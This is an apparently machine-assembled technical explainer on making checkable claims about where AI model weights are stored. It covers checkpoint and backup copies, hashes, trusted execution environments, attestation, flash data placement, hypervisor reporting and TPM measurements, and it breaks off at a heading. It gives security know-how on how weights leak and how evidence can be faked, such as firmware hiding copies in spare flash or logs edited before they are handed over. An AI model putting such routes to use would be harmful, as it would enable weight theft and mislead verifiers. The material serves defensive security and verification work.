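# Verifiable claims about where and how AI model weights are stored

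## Model weights, their copies and the claims made about them

The weights of an AI model are numbers that a training program adjusts step by step, using a large body of data, until the model performs well. The developer then saves them as a set of files, and anyone who can read those files can run the model. A storage claim is a statement that certain weights exist in a certain form, on certain devices, at a certain place and time. An exclusivity claim adds that no usable copy exists anywhere else. Either claim is verifiable to the extent that someone who distrusts the speaker can check it.

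The size of the files is the number of parameters (another word for weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 2 bytes each, the 70 billion parameters of the model used here as a running example fill 140 GB, and one trillion parameters fill 2 TB. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could protect their most capable models from theft, puts such models in the terabytes and argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That holds for theft over a low-bandwidth or closely watched network link, but size is less of an obstacle to someone with physical access, since 140 GB fits on a memory stick.

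RAND argues for guarding the weights above other assets because running a stolen model takes far fewer resources than building one. A developer needs data, better algorithms and a great deal of computing power; reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer imposes. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, and claims about how those copies are stored are of little use either.

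It also helps that weights can be isolated as a single digital artifact. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which generally cannot be, because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A weight file has a length and a location, but there are soon many copies of it.

### Where copies arise

During training, the computers save a checkpoint at regular intervals so that a hardware failure loses hours of work instead of weeks. A checkpoint usually holds more than the weights. With the common Adam optimiser (the procedure that decides how much to change each parameter), it may hold a 4-byte master copy of every parameter and two 4-byte running averages. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the example model, and a long run can leave dozens of checkpoints behind. Late checkpoints are nearly as good as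 the finished model, so a thief has little reason to wait for the 140 GB file that engineers export at the end.

After export, routine work creates more copies. Backup software duplicates the file store. Researchers copy the weights to another server to test them or train them further. Engineers convert the file to 1 byte per parameter, which gives a 70 GB version that is cheaper to run. RAND lists backups and researchers' local copies among the ways around a well-defended main copy, because the security team may not know about them. It adds copies that nobody remembers, such as leftover checkpoints and duplicates that someone meant to delete. Its examples involve other kinds of data, though nothing in them depended on what the files contained. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, which attackers exploited, and thieves took a laptop onto which a US Department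 of Veterans Affairs employee had copied records of 17.5 million people.

Deployment adds copies of the weights by design. Suppose the developer serves the model from three data centres with ten servers each. Each data centre keeps a distribution cache to reduce long-distance traffic, and every server copies the weights from that cache to its own drives. Before any customer uses the model, there are 34 copies: 30 on server drives, three in caches and the original.

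Starting the model copies it again. The server reads the file from its drive into main memory and passes it to the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has 80 GB of memory, too little for the example model, so software splits the weights across two or more accelerators, and no single one holds them all. Main memory may keep its own copy until the operating system needs the space. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that, according to RAND, let a malicious process on the same machine extract private GPU memory, possibly including weights.

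Swap files and crash dumps are easier to overlook. When an operating system runs short of memory, it moves some of the memory's contents to a swap file on the drive. After a crash, it may write a dump, a snapshot of memory that engineers use to find the fault and may forward to colleagues or a supplier. Either file can put readable weights on a drive whose owner believes it holds only encrypted ones.

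RAND's report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs (SL1) to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft data-centre standard for the highest level. As early as SL2, the organisation keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. SL2 allows untracked copies inside the network if they meet the same requirements, so an organisation could reach this level without being able to state how many copies it has. A separate RAND guide recommends a central inventory of production models, which is closer to what a storage claim needs but would miss checkpoints and researchers' copies.

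### Hashes, encryption and attestation

An exact claim about a file requires an identifier that nobody can attach to a different file. A cryptographic hash function provides one. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any length to a 256-bit digest, written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the 140 GB file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A developer can also publish the digest without revealing the weights. But the digest identifies only that exact file. The 70 GB conversion and the last checkpoint have different digests, and a thief could use either of them instead.

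When weights are encrypted at rest, the drive holds ciphertext, which is useless without the key. The question of where the weights are then has two parts, where the ciphertext is stored and who can obtain the key. RAND's SL2 benchmark specifies 256-bit encryption and a key management system that keeps the keys out of ordinary files. Encryption at rest does not protect the weights while the model runs, because the accelerators compute on plaintext.

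A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to cover that moment. It is part of a processor or machine whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the system, including its administrator. In a common design, the processor uses a key that no software can read to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, still manages the memory, but it can read only ciphertext and observe the pattern of accesses. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside such an environment.

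Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines how a developer might apply this to weights by storing them encrypted, decrypting them only in a small loader program inside the protected environment, and never releasing them from that environment. Anthropic acknowledges that in mid-2025 the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that it expected to rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. This account is a better guide to the state of the technology than the claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats from a digital-asset custodian.

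An outsider still needs evidence that a distant machine runs such a loader. That evidence starts from a hardware root of trust, a component that the outsider must accept without further proof, such as a chip with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Each later piece of evidence depends on the one before it. In *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The start-up code hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the kernel before starting that. The device stores each hash, called a measurement, where later software cannot alter it. In a scheme that only measures, a modified kernel may still start, but its measurement will be different.

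An attestation is a signed report of these measurements. (The RAND guide uses the word more loosely, to include assurances about a model's fairness or performance.) A chain of certificates links the signing key to the hardware manufacturer. Without that chain, as Gloria Z notes, the recipient learns only that some key signed a hash. A valid attestation shows only that a certain chip started certain software. If that software sends its data to another server, the data is no longer confidential, even though the hardware worked as designed.

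Birkholz and colleagues call the machine that produces the evidence the attester. The verifier appraises the evidence, typically by comparing the measurements with those expected of an approved machine, and the relying party acts on the result. In one of their use cases, a customer's device attests to the manufacturer's service, which releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only if the check succeeds. A single organisation may hold several of these roles, which matters a good deal for storage claims. If the operator of the machines also runs the verifier and writes the list of expected measurements, a regulator who relies on the result is relying on the operator's assessment of its own machines.

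### What a precise claim contains

The claim "our weights are stored securely in country X" does not specify a file, a machine or a date, and "securely" could refer to an encrypted drive or a locked door. A developer could make this claim in good faith while a second copy was stored in country Y.

A checkable claim has to state which weights it concerns (by digest), whether they are in plaintext or ciphertext, on which devices and at which site they are stored, at what time, and whether they are stored only there. The time applies to every other part of the claim, because a file of this size can cross a fast network in minutes. Filling in invented details turns the sentence about country X into five claims, each as of 09:00 UTC on 1 October 2026.

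| Part | Claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The file behind our model M is 140 GB long and has the SHA-256 digest D. | Hash the file and compare, inside a protected environment if the checker may not see the weights. |
| Form | Our drives hold the file only as ciphertext. Plaintext exists only inside confidential virtual machines whose measurements are on list L. | Examine the drives, and compare attestations with list L. |
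| Devices | The ciphertext lies on eight drives with these serial numbers, in four servers with these hardware keys. | Read the serial numbers, and have each server sign a fresh random number. |
| Site | The four servers stand in building B in country X. | Visit the building, or time signals between the servers and known places. |
| Exclusivity | No other usable copy exists, whether checkpoint, conversion, backup or cache, and nobody outside list K can obtain the key. | Audit the inventory, the logs and the key records back to training. |

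One claim can be false while the others are true. If someone ships a server abroad, its chip and software stay the same and its attestations remain valid, so good evidence about form and devices does not support the claim about the site. Similarly, a correct digest does not show whether the weights are encrypted.

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft. This statement, backed only by OpenAI's word, is close to an exclusivity claim. But it covers only what OpenAI distributes, so it would still be true if someone stole a copy. It also doesn't specify which sites hold the weights, and Microsoft runs many data centres.

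### Possession and exclusivity

A test can show that a device holds a file. If the verifier also has the weights, it can send the device a random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the whole file. Nobody can derive the answer from the published digest, because computing it requires all 140 GB. The device could still cheat by forwarding the request to another machine that has the file. To guard against this, the verifier can time the reply or require attested software on the device to compute and sign it. These defences vary in strength.

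No test of a server can show that it holds the only copy of the weights, because another copy could be stored elsewhere. If somebody copied the file to a portable drive and locked the drive in a safe, the file on the server would be unchanged. The server could then respond to every test as if no copy existed, so a dishonest operator could pass any test that an honest one passes. Logs help only if the person who made the copy could neither avoid nor alter them, and even then they cover only what left this server, not what left the training cluster a year earlier.

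Cryptographers have made the same point about deletion. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a deletion certificate for classical data can convince its recipient only that the holder deleted one copy, since the holder may have kept another. Broadbent and Islam, who introduced the problem in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), showed that there is an exception if the sender encodes the ciphertext in quantum states, which in general can't be copied. The recipient can then prove that it has given up the ability to read the message, even if the key later becomes public. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a scheme in which the client can upload the data with ordinary equipment, but the server must still be quantum. The exception doesn't apply to model weights today, because they are stored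 as classical bits on ordinary drives.

An operator can instead argue from the weights' history. Suppose that the weights left the training cluster only as ciphertext, that only attested machines ever received the key, and that the software on those machines could not export plaintext. Stray copies of the ciphertext would then be harmless, and the operator would have to account for the key instead of every file. This helps, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so the argument works only if the key, too, never left protected hardware. The history must also begin during training, when the weights first existed in readable form.

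### Who wants the evidence

An operator's own security team can inspect its buildings and question its staff, so it needs the inventory more than it needs cryptographic proof. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. But RAND also describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A team that worries about its administrators will want evidence they cannot forge.

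A developer whose model runs on another firm's machines can inspect little, and the party it distrusts physically holds the hardware. NVIDIA describes an arrangement for this case in a reference architecture for its confidential-computing products. The model arrives encrypted, a service releases the key after checking the attestation, and the customer controls the inputs, the outputs and what the system may log. The customer also wants to confirm that the approved software is running and that its data stay private. NVIDIA writes that the model provider "retains exclusive control" of the weights. This is a vendor's description of the system working as designed. It concerns control over the deployed model and does not rule out a copy that someone took before delivery.

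Regulators have an interest in how weights are stored because, as RAND argues, a developer's security choices can affect people far outside the firm, and policymakers need some way to engage with those choices. A regulator may care most about the form in which the weights are stored and their location. It also has reason to prefer evidence it can check without receiving the weights, since any copy handed over for inspection must also be guarded.

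The most demanding recipient would be a partner to a treaty on AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inference (running a trained model) is difficult to monitor because a monitor has to cover every instance. It suggests keeping the weights in a few physical locations, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a handful of others, with security, including protection against insiders, that another party can verify. A single unrecorded copy elsewhere would defeat the scheme, so the treaty partner depends above all on exclusivity. This is the one part of the claim that no test of a device can establish, and the partner has to accept it from a state that may have strong reasons to cheat.

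## Controlling which drive and memory regions hold the weights

An operator who claims that weights are on certain devices must be able to put them there and keep them there. This is fairly easy for a whole drive, since someone can read its serial number and lock the room. The operator has much less control over where the weights go inside the drive, because firmware (the drive's built-in software) selects the flash cells. Similarly, the program that loads the weights into memory does not choose which chips hold them.

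### How a flash drive stores a file

A server addresses a solid-state drive as a long list of numbered logical blocks. A table inside the drive maps each number to a physical location in the flash, and that location can change. *Introduction to Flexible Data Placement* (2026), a white paper from the storage-industry association SNIA, explains that the host (the server using the drive) has no information about which logical blocks share a piece of flash.

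The firmware changes this table constantly because it cannot overwrite flash in place. It writes in pages but can erase only whole blocks of pages. *Towards Efficient Flash Caches with Emerging NVMe Flexible Data Placement SSDs* (Allison, George and colleagues, 2025) gives typical sizes of 16 to 64 KB for pages and tens to hundreds of megabytes for erase blocks. When a program overwrites a logical block, the firmware writes the new data to a free page, points the table at that page and marks the old page invalid. The old data stays in the flash until the drive erases the erase block that contains it. Deleting a file has the same result if the host tells the drive which logical blocks it no longer needs. Ordinary read commands cannot reach the stale data, but someone who opened the drive and read its chips directly might recover it.

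Garbage collection leaves stale copies even of data that nobody has changed. When free space runs short, the firmware picks a block that contains some invalid pages, copies the valid pages elsewhere and returns the block to a pool for later erasure. Part of a weight file unchanged for a year can move because a short-lived log file shared its block. The drive then holds two copies of that part of the weights until it erases the old block.

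Engineers measure this copying by the write amplification factor, which is the amount the drive writes to flash divided by the amount the host sent. At a factor of 3, for each byte the drive receives, it writes that byte and two others that garbage collection had to move. Those two are usually older data, so the factor does not mean that the drive holds three copies of each new byte. Flash survives only a limited number of erasures, so a drive with a factor of 3 lasts about a third as long as one with a factor of 1.

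### Separate drives, namespaces and zones

Storing the weights on their own drive is the easiest arrangement to check. An auditor can match the drive's serial number, and no other file can share a block with the weights. But this wastes space, because the 140 GB example model takes up less than 4% of a 3.84 TB drive, a common size in data centres.

A namespace is a share of a drive's capacity that the host can treat as a separate drive. An operator can give one virtual machine access to the namespace with the weights and deny it to the others. Namespaces divide only logical addresses. According to SNIA, a conventional drive groups erase blocks into larger superblocks, and a superblock may contain data from several namespaces. The statement "the weights are in namespace 3" therefore describes who can address the weights, not which flash they occupy.

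Zoned namespaces (ZNS) go further by dividing a namespace into zones of fixed size, each with its own range of logical addresses. The host must write each zone in order, and the drive aborts a write that crosses a zone boundary. The host also takes over garbage collection, so it can track which data share a zone and when that zone becomes free. Sequential writing is a serious burden for a database but hardly one for a weight file, which an operator writes once and reads many times. Compatibility is the greater obstacle, because a zoned drive works only in a server whose software supports zones.

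An older feature, streams, lets the host mark writes as belonging together, but SNIA describes the mark as a hint that the drive may ignore.

### Flexible Data Placement

Flexible Data Placement (FDP) is meant to provide most of the benefit of zones without requiring software to be rewritten. Lan, Kandemir and colleagues (2026), in *FDP*, trace it to separate designs by Google and Meta, which the companies merged into a joint proposal. NVM Express, the body behind the standard NVMe interface for data-centre SSDs, ratified it in 2023. Revision 2.1 of the standard lists FDP as optional (NVM Express, 2024), so an NVMe drive need not support it.

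An FDP drive divides its flash into reclaim units, sets of blocks that it fills and later erases together, and organizes these units into one or more reclaim groups. The host can address a unit only through a reclaim unit handle, a kind of pointer that the drive keeps pointing to a unit with free space. When the host creates a namespace, it lists the handles that writes to that namespace may use.

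In *NVM Express TP4146a Flexible Data Placement Overview*, Allison and Rudelic (2023) follow a write through the drive. The host sends data for namespace A with the tag "placement handle 1, reclaim group 0". The controller looks up entry 1 in the namespace's list and finds reclaim unit handle 2, which currently points to unit 3, so the data goes there. A later write with the same tag is too large for the space left in unit 3. The controller fills unit 3, points the handle at an empty unit and puts the rest there. The host does not choose the new unit, and its tag stays the same.

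The host thus decides which data to group, and the firmware decides almost everything else. SNIA says there is "no host control of Physical Placement of Reclaim Units" and recommends against adding any. The standard provides no way to link a handle or a group to particular flash chips. In the configuration SNIA recommends, a reclaim unit is one superblock, which often contains an erase block from every plane (a subdivision of a chip) of every chip in the drive. In such a drive, an auditor who wanted to see where the weights are stored would have to be shown every chip.

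The firmware also chooses which blocks to clean, using a policy that the vendor does not expose. In *The Unreported Variable*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only this policy in simulation, keeping the workload, the host's labels and the spare capacity constant. With data labelled as hot or cold, one workload had a write amplification of 2.1 under the best policy setting, 3.9 when the simulated drive always cleaned the block with the least valid data, and about 17 when it cleaned blocks in the order it had written them. Even a host that tags its writes perfectly can't determine how often the drive moves the data or how long the stale copies last.

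#### Untagged writes

Ordinary software does not support FDP, so it sends no tags. The drive accepts these untagged writes and uses entry 0 in the namespace's list, and the firmware selects the group. If a write has an invalid tag, the drive still accepts it, chooses a unit that the namespace may use, and logs the event if the host has enabled logging for it. This makes FDP drives easy to adopt, but it also means that if an engineer copies the weights with a program that omits the tag, the copy still succeeds and the omission may go unnoticed.

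On Linux, a program can send a tag in two ways. It can bypass the file system and construct its own write commands, which gives it full control. It can also set an existing hint about a file's expected lifetime ("short", "medium", "long" or "extreme"), which, according to Lan and colleagues, experimental kernel patches translate into a handle. The kernel stores the hint with the individual file, so a copy has no hint unless the copying program sets one. Other programs can also use "extreme" for their own long-lived files, which would then share reclaim units with the weights.

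A safer arrangement makes the right handle the default. *SSD Virtualization*, a Samsung white paper (Helmick, 2026), describes a hypervisor that intercepts each virtual machine's request for a namespace and fills in a handle for that machine. An operator could similarly assign a handle to a namespace that holds only weights and leave that handle out of every other namespace's list. Even untagged writes to the namespace would then go to the correct group of units. Someone could still copy the weight file into a different namespace.

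#### Isolation after garbage collection

A handle separates data when it is written, but whether garbage collection later keeps that data separate depends on the type of handle. Allison and colleagues give an example of two handles in the same reclaim group, with data written through the first handle in units 0 and 1 and data written through the second in unit 2. If both handles are "initially isolated", garbage collection may combine valid data from all three units. If they are "persistently isolated", it may combine data from units 0 and 1 but must keep the data from unit 2 apart.

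Only the persistent type supports a lasting claim that certain units contain nothing but weights. It costs more to build, because the controller must track which handle wrote what. The manufacturer fixes the available configurations, and the drive that Allison and colleagues used had eight handles, all initially isolated. A host can read the type from one of the drive's log pages, and an operator who plans to rely on isolation should check it before buying drives in bulk.

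#### What the event log records

Debian's *enum nvme_fdp_event_type* (2025), a manual page for a Linux library, lists six standard events:

- The host left a reclaim unit partly unwritten.
- A unit stayed open beyond its time limit.
- A reset changed the handles.
- A write had an invalid placement identifier.
- The drive moved data to other flash.
- The drive changed a handle without an explicit request.

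An entry can contain a timestamp, the namespace, the group and the handle. Arch Linux's *nvme-fdp-events* (2026) documents a standard command that a host can use to fetch the entries. The drive also keeps running totals of the bytes the host has sent, the bytes written to flash and the bytes erased.

The most useful event for a storage claim is the one that reports when the drive has moved data, because a conventional drive would never reveal this. But a correctly tagged write produces no event, so the log can't serve as an inventory of what the drive contains. The events also don't record reads, and a thief only has to read the weights to copy them. NVMe drives keep a general total of data read, but a theft would raise that total much as a server restart does.

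| Means of control | What the host decides | What the drive decides | When data goes astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drive | Which drive receives the file | Everything inside the drive | An auditor may find the file on the wrong drive |
| Namespace | Which logical addresses hold the file and who may use them | Which flash it shares with other namespaces | Nothing in the drive shows it |
| Zoned namespace | Which zone holds the data, and when to clean it | Which flash makes up the zone | The drive aborts writes that break the zone's rules |
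| FDP | Which writes belong together | Which flash makes up each unit, and when to clean it | The drive accepts the write and may log an event |

### Measurements on three FDP drives

Lan and colleagues tested three Samsung PM9D3a drives, each with eight handles. The drives hold 1.88, 3.84 and 7.68 TB, and their reclaim units are about 6.44, 13.08 and 17.54 GB. They ran the same artificial workloads on each drive with FDP on and then off, usually for eight hours, and took the write amplification from the vendor's logs. Four of the six authors work for Samsung.

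In the basic test, eight programs wrote sequentially to separate regions of the drive, starting again at the beginning of their region when they reached the end. When the regions were equal, data from all eight became obsolete at the same rate, and FDP made no difference. When the regions ranged from 2% to 23% of the drive, the programs overwrote small regions sooner than large ones. Without FDP, each block then contained both obsolete and valid pages, and the drive had to move the valid ones. The figures below are for the 3.84 TB drive.

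| Workload | Write amplification without FDP | With FDP |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sequential writers, equal regions | about 1 | about 1 |
| Eight sequential writers, unequal regions | about 3 | about 1 |
| 64 sequential writers, eight sharing each handle | 4.60 | 1.83 |
| Four random and four sequential writers | 3.49 | 1.59 |
| Eight random writers | 3.95 | 3.60 |
| One random writer, 90% of the drive full of unchanging data | 1.81 | about 1 |
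| One random writer, 99% of the drive full of unchanging data | 2.51 | 2.43 |

FDP helped most when the data under each handle became obsolete at the same time, and helped little when every program wrote at random or the drive was almost full. The benefit also varies between products. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison of commercial FDP drives in which results for the same workload differed by a factor of nearly two.

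These experiments measured wear and speed under heavy writing. Nobody searched the flash for stale copies, tried to recover one or tested whether the firmware's reports were true. Weights are also an unusual load, since a server mostly reads them, and FDP does not change how reads work. The closest match is the test with 90% unchanging data, where a factor of about 1 suggests that the drive moved almost none of that data while a program wrote heavily alongside it.

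Training is closer to what the researchers tested. A cluster that keeps only the example model's latest few 840 GB checkpoints would write and discard large files in sequence. If each checkpoint had its own units, the drive could erase them without first copying any data.

### The example model on an FDP drive

If an operator writes the 140 GB file to the 3.84 TB drive through a handle that nothing else uses, starting with an empty unit, the file takes up eleven units. The first ten hold 13.08 GB each, or 130.8 GB in total, and the remaining 9.2 GB fills about 70% of the eleventh. If the handle started at a nearly full unit instead, the file could spread over twelve. The same file needs 22 units on the smallest of the three drives and eight on the largest.

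When the operator replaces the model with a new version of the same size, the first 3.9 GB of the new file fill the space left in the eleventh unit. Once the operator deletes the old version, ten units contain only stale data, and the drive can erase them whenever it needs the space. The eleventh contains 9.2 GB of old weights and 3.9 GB of new ones, so the drive must copy the new weights elsewhere before it can erase the unit. An operator could avoid this by padding each file to a whole number of units.

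Even the ten clean units may keep the old model for months on a drive that receives few writes, because FDP doesn't make the drive erase them by a certain date. A separate sanitising command makes the drive erase them. heise online's *New NVMe specifications for AI, cloud, enterprise and client applications* reports that version 2.3 of the standard lets the host apply this command to a single namespace, whereas earlier versions could only reset the whole drive.

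The running totals allow a rough check if the drive holds only the weights. After one upload, the host should have sent about 140 GB and the drive should have written about the same amount to flash. If the flash total later rises by another 140 GB and the host total does not, the drive has rewritten as much data as the whole model. This may be innocent, because drives also refresh ageing data. The check is much weaker on a shared drive, because write amplification is measured for the entire drive.

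### Drives behind a hypervisor

All of this assumes that software querying the drive gets its responses from the drive itself, which may not be true in a rented virtual machine. Cloud operators want to move virtual machines and replace hardware without disturbing customers. *Host Management of NVM Express* (Prewitt, Kulkarni and Allison, 2025) presents the view of Microsoft, where Prewitt works, that neither a migration to another server nor a change of SSD should be visible from inside the virtual machine. Anyone using a virtual machine to verify which drive holds the weights needs those changes to be visible.

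Helmick describes the mechanism, "virtualized reporting", in which the hypervisor gives the drive a template and the drive returns the template's values to the virtual machine. The template can change the identifiers of the controller and the namespace, and the altered view can extend to log pages. The purpose is benign, since it lets a virtual machine that expects namespace Y keep using that name on a drive where Y's real identifier is X. But software inside the virtual machine that reads a serial number or event log then gets what the hypervisor's owner chose to report.

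Live migration also creates a second copy of the weights. The hypervisor first sets the source drive to log every change the virtual machine makes. It copies the namespace to the target drive while the virtual machine keeps running, then uses the log to copy whatever has changed. When few changes remain, it briefly suspends access to the source drive, copies the remaining changes and starts the virtual machine on the new server. The weights are then on both drives, possibly in two buildings, until the operator clears the source drive. Helmick warns that the data travel unencrypted during the transfer, which is a serious problem if the operator relied on the drive for encryption but harmless if the weights were encrypted before being written.

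A verifier who needs evidence about particular drives must therefore collect it from the physical host or require the cloud operator to turn off migration for these machines. Both options depend on the operator's cooperation.

### Private and shared memory

When a server loads the model, it copies the weights from the drive into memory. Physical addresses are of little use for controlling where the weights sit in memory, because the hypervisor assigns those addresses and can change them. The important property is the kind of page that holds the weights.

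A confidential virtual machine divides its memory into private pages, which the hypervisor can read only as ciphertext, and shared pages, which the hypervisor can read directly. The virtual machine needs some shared pages to exchange data with the outside. Drives usually write data directly into memory, but by default the hardware keeps devices from usefully reading or altering private pages. So the drive writes to a shared page, and the operating system inside the virtual machine copies the data to a private one.

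Whether this is safe depends on when the weights are decrypted. If the file on the drive is ciphertext and software in the virtual machine decrypts it after the copy, only ciphertext enters the shared pages. If the drive handles the encryption itself, it decrypts the data before sending it, and readable weights pass through memory that the hypervisor can read. An operator could therefore truthfully say that the drive is encrypted and the virtual machine is confidential, yet still expose the whole model each time it loads.

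The weights then have to reach the accelerators. According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell chips in confidential mode encrypt transfers between processor and accelerator. Up to eight accelerators can also exchange data over encrypted links, which matters for a model too large to fit on one. Hardware access controls then have to keep the host out of the accelerator's own memory. In NVIDIA's own tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load. These tests measured a model already in operation, not the time needed to load the weights over the slower encrypted connection. The results still suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off.

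No hardware report lists which pages contain the weights, so a claim about their location in memory depends on the software that puts them there. A verifier can learn that the virtual machine started with memory protection and which software it started, then conclude from that software's code that it puts decrypted weights only in private pages.

#### Swap files and crash dumps inside the virtual machine

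The operating system inside the virtual machine can read private pages, so it can also write their contents somewhere else.

If a virtual machine has 128 GB of memory and its loader decrypts the 140 GB file into that memory before passing the weights to the accelerators, at least 12 GB won't fit. The decrypted data exists only in memory, so the operating system can free space only by writing pages to the swap file. It can't discard them and read them again later, as it could if the readable data had come straight from a file on the drive. Unless the system encrypts the swap file, readable weights end up on a drive. They are probably also outside the eleven units that the operator set aside, since the swap file may lie in another namespace and its writes have no tag for weights. The FDP log would show nothing unusual. A crash dump can also put readable weights on a drive, because it can write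 out everything in memory at once.

If the hypervisor itself moves a private page to a drive, the result is far less serious, because it only has ciphertext to move.

Operators can switch off swapping and dumps in the virtual machine, or encrypt both with a random key that exists only in private memory and disappears at shutdown. The second method makes dumps useless for debugging, so engineers will be tempted to turn readable dumps back on when something breaks. The settings should therefore be part of the software image that the hardware measures at start-up, because otherwise an administrator could change them without changing the measurement.

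### Attesting the drive's firmware

For data at rest, the operator can show a verifier the host's request to put the weights in a certain place and the drive's report of what it did. Neither is good evidence if the firmware gives false reports. Every SSD has spare flash that the host cannot address. One SNIA calculation assumes 10%, which would be 384 GB on a 3.84 TB drive, enough for two copies of the example model. Altered firmware could hide both copies there and still report perfect isolation.

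The remedy is to attest the drive in the same way as a server. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard lets a device such as a drive supply signed measurements of its firmware. A second standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects the connection between the device and the processor. A third, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), builds on both and lets a confidential virtual machine accept a checked device into its protected area.

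*SSD Virtualization* (Helmick, 2025), a conference talk that preceded the white paper of the same name, lists all three among the existing building blocks for sharing drives between tenants, though a given drive may not implement them. The talk lists "TDISP extended into the SSD" as a possible future feature, along with two projects of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs: Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a chip, and LOCK, which deals with a drive's encryption keys. An operator who wants to rely on any of these has to ask whether the exact drive model and firmware version support it.

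Even with attested firmware, whoever passes the drive's log to the verifier could edit it, because the fields that Allison and Rudelic list for an FDP event don't include a signature. The verifier would need attested software to read the log over a protected connection, with no hypervisor supplying the responses. The verifier would also have to trust that the approved firmware does what the manufacturer says.

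Until drives offer all this, FDP is mainly a way to keep weights apart from other data and make them easier to erase. An operator that has to convince an outsider is better off storing the weights on whole drives that hold nothing else. The outsider can count those drives, compare their serial numbers and seal them in place without having to trust a log. Stale copies can still exist, but they stay on drives with known serial numbers.

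## Attesting the machine's configuration and the identity of the weights

Attestation can give an outsider evidence about which files a set of drives contains and what software reads them. Sealing the drives and noting their serial numbers does not provide this information.

### From power-on to a running system

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own signing keys and a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of the registers used for start-up. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which means that the TPM computes

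new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ joins two strings of bytes. These registers return to a fixed starting value when the machine restarts. During start-up, each program in the chain extends a register with the hash of the next one before running it. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they started. A malicious kernel can add further measurements but cannot remove its own, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that would bring the register back to the expected value.

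Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM only records measurements that other components send it. If the first piece of firmware sends the hash of an approved bootloader and then runs a different bootloader, the TPM still records the approved bootloader's hash.

For a confidential virtual machine, the processor takes the first measurement by hashing the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory at launch. It later includes the hash in a signed report. AMD calls its version of this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines for its customers, documents a launch measurement that covers the virtual machine's firmware and kernel. This measurement does not cover the host, which controls the physical drives, so an operator who wants to show how the host handles those drives needs a second report, from the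 host's own TPM.

Software that starts after launch needs another mechanism. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) provides one. IMA hashes files as programs access them, logs each file's path and hash, and extends a register with every entry. The register is typically PCR 10 of a TPM or, on Intel TDX, a runtime measurement register (RTMR). An administrator could edit the log, but the verifier would detect a missing line by recomputing the register's value from the log and comparing it with the signed value.

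A policy file determines what IMA measures. If the policy covers only executable programs, the log will include the inference server (the program that runs the model) but not the weights.

### The challenge and the signed report

A signed report with all the right measurements could be a year old. To rule this out, the verifier starts by choosing a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The exchange then runs as follows:

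1. The verifier sends the nonce to the machine.
2. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM or the processor, which signs it together with the measurements.
3. The machine returns the signed report, the log and the certificates for the signing key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
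5. The verifier checks the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log and compares the measurements with its reference values, the ones it expects from an approved machine.

A confidential virtual machine's report also contains the platform's security firmware version and a flag showing whether debug mode is on. The verifier has to check both. In debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's memory.

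Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the exchange on a software-emulated TPM, with one register holding a digest that stood in for the model. The verifier accepted a fresh report with the expected digest. It found a mismatch when Sokolov extended the register with a different digest, and it rejected the first report when Sokolov replayed it against a new nonce. Sokolov acknowledges that this demonstrates only the protocol. An emulated TPM gives no hardware protection, and Sokolov did not hash a real model.

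A nonce requires a live exchange with each machine. Birkholz and colleagues also allow timestamps, which need synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which a trusted source sends out periodically and every machine includes in its reports. Both are easier to run across thousands of servers, but the verifier has to accept any report made within a certain period.

#### Revocation and reference values

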